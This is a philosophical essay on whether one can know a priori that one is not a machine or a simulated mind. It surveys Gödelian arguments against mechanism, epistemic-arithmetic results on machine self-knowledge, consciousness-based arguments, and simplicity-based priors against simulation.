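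Lucas later argued that whoever proposes a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, answers that no program can list all and only the consistent machines. Someone who could always pick a consistent machine would therefore already have an ability that machines lack, which is what Lucas wanted to prove.

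Krajewski also proves that any computable version of Lucas's method gives inconsistent responses. Suppose such a method takes the program of any consistent machine and responds with a sentence that the machine does not prove. Because the method is computable, some machine proves exactly the sentences that the method gives as responses. If these responses were consistent, this machine would be too, so the method would have to respond with a sentence that the machine does not prove. But that sentence would be one of the responses, so the machine would prove it. The responses must therefore be inconsistent. Lucas could say that his method isn't computable, but then he would be assuming his conclusion.

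Lucas might instead claim to know that he himself is consistent. When Putnam suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines, Lucas replied that our contradictions are more like malfunctions. We withdraw them when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent system in classical logic proves every sentence. This accurately describes how people behave, and Krajewski agrees that we are probably consistent at a fundamental level, but it is far from a proof. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built a system without noticing that it contained a contradiction.

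Krajewski imagines robots on the Moon, descended from machines that humans started off. They evolve until one of them, Luke, has exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities and a program too intricate for anyone to analyse. Luke would be tempted to use Lucas's argument against Lucas, and would be convinced that he was better than any human mind. Luke is the kind of duplicate that Lucas hoped to show was impossible, and Lucas's reasoning leads Luke to a false conclusion.

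### Gödel's own conclusion

Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person may well be a machine, as long as the person cannot tell which one. Gödel had already allowed, in a 1951 lecture, that some finite rule might produce everything the human mind could ever prove. If so, we could never know with mathematical certainty that all the rule's results were correct. The mind would be a machine that could not fully understand its own workings, and it would mistake this inability for a lack of limits.

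Gödel thought he could prove a disjunction: either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that it could never solve by any proof, or both. The problems he had in mind concern whether certain equations have solutions in whole numbers. Suppose some machine produces exactly what the idealised human mind can prove, and the mind proves only truths. Then the machine is sound, so by the first incompleteness theorem there is a truth of arithmetic that it never produces. The mind cannot prove this truth either, and it cannot prove the denial, because the denial is false.

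Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first half was true and the second false, but did not think he could prove either. He also thought each half counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, it does more than the brain, which appears to be one. If there are mathematical truths we cannot know, he argued, mathematics cannot be merely our creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. That last claim is doubtful, since people write computer programs without knowing all their properties.

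Gödel distinguished proof from evidence. In 1972 he told the philosopher Hao Wang, in a remark Krajewski quotes, that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and might "even be empirically discoverable", although nobody could prove that it was equivalent. Chalmers explains why these claims need not conflict. If scientists scanned my brain and told me which program it runs, I would have learned this through my senses, from outside the program. I might then conclude that the program was consistent, and no theorem rules this out. A contradiction would arise only if the program could reach the same conclusion unaided. Chalmers thinks that if we are formal systems, we certainly cannot discover which ones by introspection.

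### A formal theory of what a mind can know

To find out exactly what Gödel's theorems imply about the mind, one has to state one's assumptions about it. William Reinhardt and others did this with epistemic arithmetic, which adds a symbol K to Peano arithmetic. "Kφ" means that an idealised mind knows φ, in the sense that it could prove it. Four axioms govern K:

1. If φ is a truth of logic, then Kφ.
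2. If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ. The mind can draw the consequences of what it knows.
3. If Kφ, then φ. The mind knows only truths.
4. If Kφ, then KKφ. When the mind knows something, it knows that it knows it.

The mind also knows the axioms of arithmetic and these four axioms. Because it knows the third, it knows that whatever it knows is true. A fuller version of the theory adds axioms for truth, which allow claims about everything the mind knows at once. Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this fuller theory in 1986.

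No human being is like this mind, which knows every truth of logic, even though most of them contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants it so much power to help Lucas's argument, because the more the mind can do, the easier it should be to show that no machine matches it.

Reinhardt distinguished three claims that people might mean by saying that the mind is a machine. In the symbols below, Fe is the output of program number e in some list of all programs, and ∃e means "there is a number e such that". Here K also stands for everything the mind knows. The claims cover only its knowledge of arithmetic.

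| Claim | In symbols | Is it consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is some machine | ∃e (K = Fe) | Yes, as Reinhardt proved in 1985 |
| The mind knows that it is some machine | K ∃e (K = Fe) | Yes, as Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows itself to be | ∃e K (K = Fe) | No, as Reinhardt proved in 1985 |

Lucas needs to refute the first claim, but Reinhardt's result means that nobody can do so from these axioms. Koellner sees no assumption in Lucas or in Penrose's first book that the axioms leave out. Carlson's result goes further by allowing the mind to be a machine and to know that it is one.

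The second and third claims differ only in the order of K and ∃e, and Koellner suspects that confusing them has led people to think they had refuted mechanism. Similarly, I know that somebody is the tallest person in Norway, but I don't know who.

Cheng explains that a mind cannot find its own program by mechanically searching the list of programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can sort programs into those that have a given output and those that do not. This is true even when the output is nothing at all, so the limit is not specific to self-knowledge.

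### Why the mind cannot know which machine it is

Suppose I know I am machine number e, and I know everything I know is true. Then I know that everything machine e produces is true. Truths never contradict each other, so I can prove that machine e is consistent. Since machine e produces whatever I can prove, it proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent machine does that, but machine e is consistent because it produces only truths. So I cannot know both that I am machine e and that everything I know is true.

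Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a streamlined proof that does not go through the second theorem. He asks us to imagine telling a machine to list everything it knows. To say that the machine "knows" a sentence then means only that the sentence is on its list. Gödel's coding provides a sentence D that is true exactly when program e never prints D. If I am program e and know it, I can reason as follows:

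1. Suppose that D is false. Then program e prints D.
2. I am program e, so I know D.
3. Whatever I know is true, so D is true after all.
4. So D cannot be false, and must be true.

I know every premise in this reasoning, so I also know its conclusion, D. Then D is on my list, so program e prints it and D is false, which is a contradiction. The last stage depends on my *knowing* that whatever I know is true. If this were true but I didn't know it, the four steps would still be sound, but I might not be able to carry them out.

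A mind that knows itself to be truthful can also know that it is some machine. It can then conclude that the machine it is, whichever that may be, is consistent. This does not contradict the second incompleteness theorem, which rules out a proof that uses the machine's actual specification. The mind can be certain that "the machine I am" is consistent, much as someone can know "I am here now" without knowing where they are. But if somebody shows it the code of program e, which is in fact its own program, it cannot prove that e is consistent.

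### A machine that knows its own code

If knowledge of one's own truthfulness causes the trouble, a machine that lacks it might be able to know its own code. Alexander (2018) constructs such a machine in *A machine that knows its own code*. For each number n, he lists axioms that include arithmetic, the axioms for K except the one about truthfulness, and the statement that what the machine knows is exactly what program n prints. The machine also knows each of these axioms. A program can print all the consequences of such a list, but for most n its output differs from program n's, which makes the statement about program n false. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which also explains how a program can print its own source code, guarantees that the two outputs are the same for some n. For that n, the statement and the other axioms are true, and the machine knows nothing false.

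The resulting machine knows exactly which program it is, and it is truthful, but it does not know that it is truthful. Alexander could not have fixed this by adding another axiom, because the machine could then have proved D and contradicted itself. Together with Carlson's result, this means that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is *some* machine, or it can know exactly which machine it is, but it cannot know both its code and its truthfulness.

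The limit applies only to self-knowledge. Alexander also reports that one can arrange a series of machines in a ranking so that each knows the exact code of all of them, including itself, and knows that those below it are truthful. A machine can then know both the code and the truthfulness of one ranked below it, though the lower machine cannot know both about itself.

"Knows" has a weak sense here. Alexander's machine was given its code as an axiom and did not discover it by introspection. The code counts as knowledge because it is true and the machine can derive consequences from it. Carlson's theorem similarly shows that a mind can know it is a machine without contradiction, but it doesn't show how a mind that began without this knowledge could reason its way to it.

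### Penrose's second argument

Penrose put forward a new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers found it much better than the first because it does not require anyone to inspect a vast program and judge it sound. Suppose that my reasoning powers are those of a formal system F. I know that I am sound, so F must be sound. Adding the statement "I am F" to F gives a larger system, which must also be sound because the statement is true on this supposition. I can therefore conclude that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But on the same supposition, my powers are those of the larger system, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

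This shows only that I cannot *know* I am F. Even so, it would seem to rule out learning from a brain scan which system I am. Chalmers came to think that the fault lies in the premise that I know I am sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he derived a contradiction that does not depend on whether I am a machine. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence", and suppose that I am certain of my own consistency. If I believed the sentence, I would notice that I believed it, but I would also believe what it says, that I don't. I would then be inconsistent. So if I am consistent, I do not believe the sentence, and it is true. Since I can follow this reasoning and am certain that I am consistent, I come to believe the sentence, which contradicts the conclusion that I do not.

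Epistemic arithmetic avoids this problem, even though its mind knows that it is truthful, because its language is restricted. K attaches to a sentence to make a longer one, as "it is known that" does in English. It does not apply to the code numbers of sentences, so nobody can use it to write a sentence that says it is itself not known. The problem returns if the mind knows its own code. Once the mind knows that it is program e, "I know φ" becomes equivalent to "program e prints φ". Arithmetic can express "program e prints φ" using code numbers, so the self-denying sentence can be written after all, as D.

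People can say "I do not know this sentence", so the restriction may seem to make things too easy. Logicians have therefore looked at theories that allow such sentences. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make his premises inconsistent. According to *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way, but there is a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy leads to a sound argument. Whether the strategy succeeds therefore depends on which theory of truth one accepts, and logicians have not agreed on one.

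Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) tests the argument in another theory of this kind, where Gödel's disjunction is again a theorem. According to Cheng's summary of the results, Penrose's argument fails in this theory, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted in it. Koellner concludes that if "the mind is a machine" has a definite meaning, it may be a statement that no proof could ever settle.

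### From output to origin

A claim's consistency with some axioms is only a weak point in its favour. The axioms of epistemic arithmetic are also consistent with the mind's *not* being a machine. A mind that knew every truth of arithmetic would satisfy them, and no machine could match it, because no program prints all those truths and nothing false. Reinhardt and Carlson's results therefore remove one reason for thinking that I couldn't be a machine, but they give me no reason to be more confident that I am one.

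The results also concern an ideal mathematician with unlimited time. A real mathematician proves only finitely many theorems, and a program can print exactly those theorems from a stored list. The question of whether some machine matches a person's output is therefore trivial for actual people. It is interesting only if it concerns what a person could prove in principle, and it is far from clear that this is well defined. Koellner uses the idealisation throughout, but says he is sceptical of the terms of the debate.

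Even a proof that my ideal output matches a machine's would not show that I am artificial. Two thinkers can produce the same theorems even if engineers built one and lightning created the other, as in the story of Swampman. Krajewski's Luke is hard to classify as artificial or not, because people made his distant ancestors but nobody designed him.

A proof that I am not a Turing machine also would not show that nobody made me. Lucas says explicitly that the dispute is about how minds operate, not how they come into being. He thought people might one day build something out of valves and relays so complicated that it had a mind of its own and answered Gödel's question correctly. He would have refused to call it a machine, but he compared building it to having children.

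## Arguments from being conscious to not being a program

Lucas looked for a theorem that a person could prove and a machine could not. Another argument relies on something every waking person has, which is consciousness. In Thomas Nagel's well-known phrase, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The argument runs:

1. I am conscious.
2. No digital computation is conscious.
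3. So I am not a digital computation.

If the premises are true, I am not a sim running on an ordinary computer. A digital copy of me would also have no experiences and perhaps no thoughts, so it would not count as one of the duplicates in the duplicate argument.

Few philosophers doubt that they are conscious. In *Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2014) call it "the one fact I am absolutely certain of". It is harder to say whether I can know that no computation is conscious, and whether I can know it without studying brains or computers.

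### Searle's room and Searle's rainstorm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in stories and questions. He follows the rules and passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

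Some critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. Others propose a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then has the man open and close valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but he thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce a mind. He adds that we have no more reason to expect simulated understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to drench us.

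A commenter on the online essay *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers the rainstorm comparison well by pointing out that a simulated calculator really does add. The comparison therefore helps only people who already think consciousness is more like rain than like addition.

Searle's case against programs is close to a priori, since it rests on a thought experiment and on what he would notice about his own understanding. But it establishes less than the argument needs. Searle accepts that a digital computer can think, in the sense that brains think and can be described as running any number of programs. He denies only that running the right program is enough for thinking. He says a thinking thing must also have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that whether other materials have them is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. So if Searle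 is right, I can infer from my own understanding that I am not merely a program, but I can't rule out being a silicon computer without empirical evidence that silicon lacks the right powers.

Searle later gave a more purely conceptual argument, summarised in a New York Review of Books review of one of his books. He claimed that a mindless computer runs a program only in the sense that people, who have minds, can interpret its operations that way. If so, nobody can explain minds as programs, because programs already depend on minds. This would support the premise about computation without any neuroscience. But it is doubtful that running a program is always a matter of interpretation. One can count a machine as running a program only if its parts cause one another to change state in exactly the pattern the program specifies, and whether they do seems to be a fact about the machine.

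### What integrated information theory measures

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) offers a reason to deny that computers are conscious without relying on intuitions about pipes. Tononi starts from features that all experience supposedly has and asks what a physical system must be like to account for them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes IIT as a theory of "what the physical system can do to itself", rather than of the abstract computation the system carries out.

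The theory's central quantity, Φ ("phi"), measures how much more information a system generates as a whole than its parts do separately. If signals only move forwards through a system, Φ is zero. Feedback can raise it, because what each part does next then depends on the state of the rest. Two systems can therefore do the same job and differ in Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses three small systems that compute the same function and go through the same overall changes, but have different causal structures. Even inactive parts, such as silent neurons, contribute to Φ.

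On this theory, consciousness belongs to a system that can't be divided into subsystems with a higher Φ than its own. Tononi and Koch think a large part of the brain is such a system. In a computer, each transistor's next state depends on only a few others, so they expect the machine to divide into many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever software it runs. A simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, and in their view a simulation of a brain does not produce experience either. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* that, if the theory is right, a computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without replicating our experience.

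Integrated information theory starts from introspection, but its conclusion about computers needs evidence. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) defends the theory's method and accepts that confidence in its implications for machines depends on how well the theory does in tests on humans. The conclusion also depends on how engineers wire computers, and Tononi and Koch say only that they "suspect" a computer would break down in this way.

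Because IIT ties consciousness to wiring, someone who wonders whether they are a sim needs to know how the machine running them would be wired. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the theory potentially very liberal about machines, since engineers could easily design ones with as high a degree of consciousness as they liked. I only know how computers in my own world are wired. If someone is simulating that world, I have never seen the machine they are using, so I can't conclude from IIT alone that its Φ is low.

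### Consciousness as a property of living things

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He mainly argues against the idea that what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of. Engineers guarantee this separation in computers so that the same program gives the same result on different machines, but there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to work this way.

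Seth gives several examples. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes help protect the cell from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so its signalling is linked to its metabolism. Nitric oxide, which neurons also use as a signal, drifts freely through cell membranes, and an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Neurons also depend on timing, whereas a Turing machine depends only on the order of its steps. Another argument concerns energy. Software can outlive any particular machine because computers constantly correct errors, which takes a lot of energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them.

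This is evidence about cells, and Seth offers it as a reason to doubt that computers could be conscious, not as proof that they can't be. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* features Seth, but its title is stronger than the line it quotes from one of Seth's essays, that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

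McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, doubts that the evidence can favour either side. Suppose experiments show that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Broadcasting may be enough for consciousness wherever it happens, or it may be enough only in a living body. Every subject in the experiments was alive, so the results fit both views. McClelland thinks nobody can justify a verdict on whether a sophisticated AI is conscious without explaining why any physical process comes with experience, and no current theory explains this. If he is right, nobody knows whether the premise about computation is true.

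A premise that nobody knows to be true can still affect credence. Suppose I start with even odds between being an ordinary human and being a digital sim, and I think there is a 10% chance that digital sims are conscious. An ordinary human who is awake and wondering about this is certain to be conscious. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, so noticing that I am conscious lowers my credence that I am a sim from 50% to about 9%, or odds of 1 to 10.

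But this treats the experience itself as my evidence. A digital sim that functions as I do would also *judge* that it was conscious, whether or not it was. If my evidence is only that I make this judgement, the likelihood ratio is 1, and my credence stays at 50%.

### Twin Tononi

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, presses this point with a story about Tononi. Tiny robots enter Tononi's brain without his knowledge and shut down his neurons one by one, while an external computer takes over their work. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi, who still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When asked how he knows that he isn't a digital simulation, he replies, exactly as the original Tononi would, that he is conscious and that, according to the theory, no such simulation would be.

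Shanahan expects that Twin Tononi, on seeing a scan of his own head, would give up the theory before his claim to be conscious. The original Tononi would have to say that his twin is wrong, but it is hard to see what makes his own claim any better. A machine could measure its own Φ and report the result. If engineers replaced its parts with digital ones that worked the same way but had low Φ, it would correctly report that it was not conscious. Tononi's brain makes no such measurement. He and his twin say the same things because of matching chains of causes, and Φ plays no part in either chain.

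Defenders of the argument can answer that my evidence is what I feel, not the chain of causes that makes me speak. If I have a headache, my evidence is the headache, which a duplicate that feels nothing doesn't have. Chalmers doesn't think such a duplicate is possible in practice, but he remarks that if one existed, there would be "nobody in there to be wrong". I think this answer successfully defends my claim to be conscious. A recording of someone saying "I am in pain" gives me no reason to doubt my own pain, and neither does an unconscious duplicate, however well it converses.

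Introspection can show me that I am conscious, but it does not support the premise that no computer program is conscious. Babic and Wilson (2026) argue in *The Problem of Other AI Minds* that if a being finds by introspection that it is conscious, this outweighs any indirect evidence that it is not. A conscious computer, if one existed, could therefore refute the premise by noticing its own experience. If a reliable scan showed that I was digital, I would keep my belief that I am conscious and drop the premise, but I may rely on it until then. However certain I am that I am conscious, the conclusion that I am not a program is only as secure as the theory behind that premise.

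Shanahan suggests testing how far someone trusts that theory by offering them $10,000 to let a computer take over from their neurons, endure torture in that state, and then return to biological form with no memory of it. If the theory is right, they will feel nothing. Shanahan predicts that no one would agree. Someone could trust the theory and still consistently refuse, since even a 5% chance of real torture is a good reason to turn the money down, but if everyone refused, that would suggest that hardly anyone is certain of the theory.

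### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The premise about computation conflicts with substrate independence, the claim that the right computation would be conscious whatever material runs it. Bostrom's argument that we may well be simulated relies on this claim. Chalmers (1995) makes the best-known case for it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.

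In a thought experiment, I watch basketball players in bright red and yellow uniforms while surgeons replace my neurons with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, so my behaviour never changes. If the final, all-silicon version of me feels nothing, then my experience either vanished suddenly at some point or faded.

If experience vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron could switch a whole field of vivid experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law of nature has such a jump in it. If experience faded, there would be someone at a halfway stage, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees only a tepid pink but sincerely describes a bright red. He is conscious and rational, and his mind functions normally, yet he is mistaken about almost everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that the experience never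 faded and that the silicon version is conscious.

In Searle's earlier version, when chips have replaced only some of the neurons, the patient realises in horror that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that this horror could not occur anywhere in the patient's brain, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was enjoying the game, and the chips are only doing the work of the neurons they replaced.

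In a second version, surgeons leave a small part of my brain in place and install a silicon copy beside it, with a switch between the two. If silicon produced blue experiences where neurons produced red ones, each flip of the switch would change the colours I experience, and I would never notice. Chalmers says someone could in principle carry out this experiment, and he is sure that the subject would report no change. But the subject would report no change on either theory, because the silicon copy does the same job. By the rule about likelihood ratios, that report can't help us choose between them.

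Chalmers acknowledges that none of this is a proof. He grants that fading experience may involve no contradiction, but claims that it doesn't happen under the actual laws of nature. That claim rests partly on the observation that rational, conscious people are usually right about what they are experiencing. The case for substrate independence is therefore partly empirical, like the case against it.

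Seth reports Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on material, the patient's experience would change, and he might not notice. Seth adds that chips that do everything neurons do may be impossible, given facts like those about nitric oxide. Their impossibility wouldn't refute Chalmers's principle, which says only that *if* a system has the same functional organisation as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. But if such systems can't exist, the principle wouldn't help show that real computers could be conscious.

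Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, accepts the chip replacement for the sake of argument and tries to avoid both of Chalmers's options. He compares the brain to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. Partway through, it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Likewise, if an experience is a pattern of *brain* activity, then at the halfway stage there is no fact about whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, though he definitely has no other. So Joe is not a clearly conscious person who is wrong about what he feels.

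Mogensen has to assume that consciousness can have borderline cases and that the parts of an experience depend on the whole, both of which are controversial. Without the second assumption, surgeons could replace the neurons for vision first and leave Joe blind but convinced that he could see. Both assumptions seem to me reasonable enough that the premise about computation remains defensible, though they give no reason to believe the premise.

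A brain made of chips also differs from a program on an ordinary computer. If each chip sits where a neuron sat and affects its neighbours in the same way, a supporter of IIT could accept that the silicon brain is conscious. Chalmers tries to get from the silicon brain to the program by replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's tasks until one person does all the work and keeps records on paper. A supporter of IIT will object here, because one clerk with a pile of paper does not have a brain's causal structure. Shanahan's story, in which the work moves to an external computer, directly addresses this objection.

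### Can a mind tell what it is made of?

On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik asks whether you could tell by introspection which of two differently built minds you were. He imagines that someone replaces your neurons with equivalent chips while you are unconscious. He thinks that when you wake up, you can't tell whether you have neurons or chips. You might find out from a mirror or a doctor, but that would be evidence from outside.

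Tomasik raised the question to decide which minds deserve moral concern, but his answer seems right for introspection too. When I introspect, I notice a pain or a colour, but not the material that produces it. People had brains for thousands of years without feeling their neurons, and Aristotle could not have corrected his mistake about the brain by introspecting.

But Tomasik's test assumes that somebody wakes up in either case. If no computation is conscious and the chips amount to one, then nobody wakes up with chips, and anyone who does wake up can infer that they have neurons. This is the original argument again, and it still depends on the premise that no computation is conscious. I can tell by introspection that I am awake, but I need a theory of consciousness to infer from that what is in my head.

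In 2016 Tomasik added that "telling" is hard to define. A Windows computer might correctly print that it is not running a Mac operating system, but we would hardly call this introspection. A person who can't speak or move may still know what they are feeling. Making a correct statement about one's own construction is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for self-knowledge, which also complicates experiments on introspection in language models.

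### Brains in pods and minds made of living parts

Even if the argument were sound and I knew both premises, it would rule out only the last of the four cases, the sim, and only if the sim ran on a digital computer rather than a machine that worked on other principles. Neo, lying in his pod, could use the same argument and correctly conclude that he is not a computation, even though a computer produces everything he sees. Tomasik describes how someone could gradually create Neo's situation by replacing the signals from the eyes, then the ears, then the skin, with artificial ones that carry the same data.

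It also leaves room for artificial minds. Searle says that a man-made machine could obviously think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and he allows that quite different chemistry might work as well. Supporters of IIT would also accept silicon with the right causal structure. Seth thinks that conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he does not insist that life be based on carbon. Some researchers already connect living neurons to computers. If engineers grew a whole conscious brain from such cells, it could use the argument to conclude correctly that it was not a program, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody had made it.

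## The view that simulation is improbable before any evidence

The arguments from meaning, logic and consciousness are all attempts to find something that a simulated or artificial duplicate of me would lack. On another view, the duplicate may be conscious and may reason exactly as I do, but I can still be confident that I am not simulated because simulation is very improbable before any evidence. This prior probability comes from reason alone, whereas the guests in the robot hotel got theirs from a head count.

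The reply is to reject the third premise of the duplicate argument, that reasoning which gives the same answer in both cases does not establish that answer in either. The premise may be true if "establish" means "prove", but reasoning can make a conclusion probable even though it would mislead someone in an unusual situation.

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that it is highly improbable that he is in a simulation, because simulation scenarios are less probable a priori than ordinary ones and his evidence is more likely in ordinary ones. In a simulation scenario, as he defines it, a program generates a subject's experiences by simulating an ordinary subject and their environment. He isn't certain that a program could generate experiences at all, but if none could, simulation would have a prior probability of zero and his case would be stronger.

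### Why learning requires a bias

Some possible worlds match ours in everything anyone has observed until today, but in them everything turns into plum jam tomorrow. Our evidence is equally likely in those worlds and in worlds that carry on as usual, so it cannot change the odds between them. Schwarz argues that if we are right to be confident that there will be no jam, the jam worlds must have had a very low probability before we observed anything.

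He makes the same point about ordinary science in an earlier post, *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?* Suppose you have seen 112 ravens, all black. You should expect the next one to be black too, although your evidence doesn't guarantee it. This is rational only if "112 black ravens and then another black one" had a higher prior than "112 black ravens and then one of another colour". Someone who gave every possible sequence of black and white ravens the same prior would still think, after seeing 112 black ones, that the next was as likely to be white as black, so past observations would never affect their predictions.

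Perception needs a similar bias. Schwarz could be having all his present experiences of typing in a café while he is Napoleon directing troops on a battlefield. His experiences can't rule this out, but he thinks it deserves almost no credence.

Schwarz then applies the point to simulations. If the trees in a simulation are not real trees, the simulation deceives its inhabitants as thoroughly as the Napoleon scenario does. If they are real trees, as Chalmers holds, the simulation need not deceive anyone about trees, but it adds an outer layer of reality that nobody inside has observed. Schwarz compares this layer to a crowd of angels in the café, made of ectoplasm that never interacts with ordinary matter. He can't rule out the angels either, but he writes that "layers of reality should not be multiplied without necessity".

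His other premise is that most programs that generate a simulation scenario would produce poorer and more chaotic experiences than his. Schwarz rejects the objection that whoever runs a simulation would want it to be coherent, because the computers might have formed by random fluctuations of matter, and even if somebody built them, we know nothing a priori about the builders' aims. This premise is weaker than the first. There are infinitely many possible programs, so "most" has no clear meaning without a way to count them, and Schwarz himself puts the word in quotation marks. The premise also holds only if his definition covers programs that simulate a subject badly, because a program that succeeds in simulating an ordinary subject gives that subject ordinary experiences.

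### Simpler and better explanations

Schwarz gets his low prior from the principle that sceptical scenarios deserve little credence. Other philosophers, called explanationists, prefer to derive it from what makes any explanation good. Bertrand Russell thought that the idea that life is a dream was possible but "a less simple hypothesis" than the common-sense one, in a passage that Beebe (2017) quotes in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*

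It is hard to say why the simulation hypothesis is less simple than the ordinary one. A sceptic can copy the ordinary hypothesis item by item, so that for every physical object there is a computer file that causes the same experiences. Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that this copy still needs an extra rule to stop two files from recording the same location. The ordinary hypothesis needs no such rule, because being a solid object already rules out sharing a place with another. *Skepticism and elegance* (2013) objects that Vogel overlooks the gap between having a property and appearing to have it. A ball's roundness doesn't explain why it looks round without some account of light, eyes and brains, so the ordinary hypothesis needs extra rules too.

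Harman and Kulkarni (2003), in *Inductive Simplicity and the Matrix*, locate the complexity in how the Matrix hypothesis is used to make predictions. To predict what the Matrix will show me when I drop a glass, I have to work out what a real glass would do and then add that the Matrix will make it look that way. The Matrix hypothesis therefore adds a claim to the ordinary hypothesis, and the same claim could be added just as well to any other. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from examples, shows that in certain problems a policy of choosing rules from less flexible classes leads to fewer errors on new cases. Harman and Kulkarni suggest extending this result to the Matrix. But the result is about errors of prediction, and someone who believed in a perfect Matrix would make exactly the same predictions as everyone else. The result therefore gives no reason to think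 that the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true.

Huemer (2016) gives the most developed version of this view in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*. He distinguishes a broad hypothesis, that I am a brain in a vat and scientists are giving me experiences of some kind, from a narrow one, that those experiences are like a normal person's. The broad hypothesis predicts almost nothing. Huemer had a computer generate 200 images by assigning a random colour to each of a million pixels, and they all looked like static. If a vat could produce any sequence of experiences with equal probability, then almost every brain in a vat would experience something like static.

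A sceptic may say that we should think about the scientists instead, since they choose the experiences. Huemer replies that the scientists would need to want to simulate a bland life in the early twenty-first century in particular, rather than one designed for pleasure, comedy or moral improvement. They would also need nearly perfect equipment and the skill to write a gigantic program with no visible bugs. He argues that most versions of the story would give us different experiences from the ones we have.

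The sceptic can retreat to the narrow hypothesis, which does predict coherent experience. But then the rules of probability give:

P(vat and coherent experience) = P(vat) × P(coherent experience, given a vat)

The second factor is the same small number as before, moved from the likelihood into the prior, so the narrow hypothesis is no better off. The ordinary hypothesis also has to assume a world of lasting objects and regular laws before it predicts coherent experience. The vat story needs that assumption too, since brains and computers are lasting objects, but it still doesn't predict that the brain's experiences will be coherent.

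Huemer's argument depends on our knowing nothing about the scientists. He says that if someone proposed a strange mechanism that could explain only experiences like ours, we would treat it as a new scientific theory, as people came to treat Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves. So if we had good evidence that advanced civilisations mostly simulate lives like ours, a simulation hypothesis could predict our experiences without an arbitrary assumption, and Huemer's reason for giving it a low probability would be weaker.

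It is also unclear how much simplicity should raise a hypothesis's probability. Bradley (2024), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, considers worlds with no simulation, with one simulation, with a simulation inside that simulation, and so on without end. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all be equal, and Bradley thinks the only non-arbitrary way to assign them makes the world with no simulation the most probable. But the probabilities may fall slowly from there. If each extra layer makes a world half as probable as the one before, the world with no simulation gets 50%. If each makes it 90% as probable, that world gets only 10%, though it is still more probable than any single rival. Bradley concludes that simplicity favours the ordinary hypothesis but leaves scepticism a serious alternative.

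### Knowing a contingent fact a priori

"I am not in a simulation" is contingent, meaning that it could have been false. It is also deeply contingent, because understanding the sentence does not guarantee that anything in the world makes it true. "I am here now" is contingent but not deeply contingent, since understanding it does guarantee this. Many philosophers have thought that nothing deeply contingent can be known a priori, which would mean that I cannot know by reasoning alone that I am not simulated.

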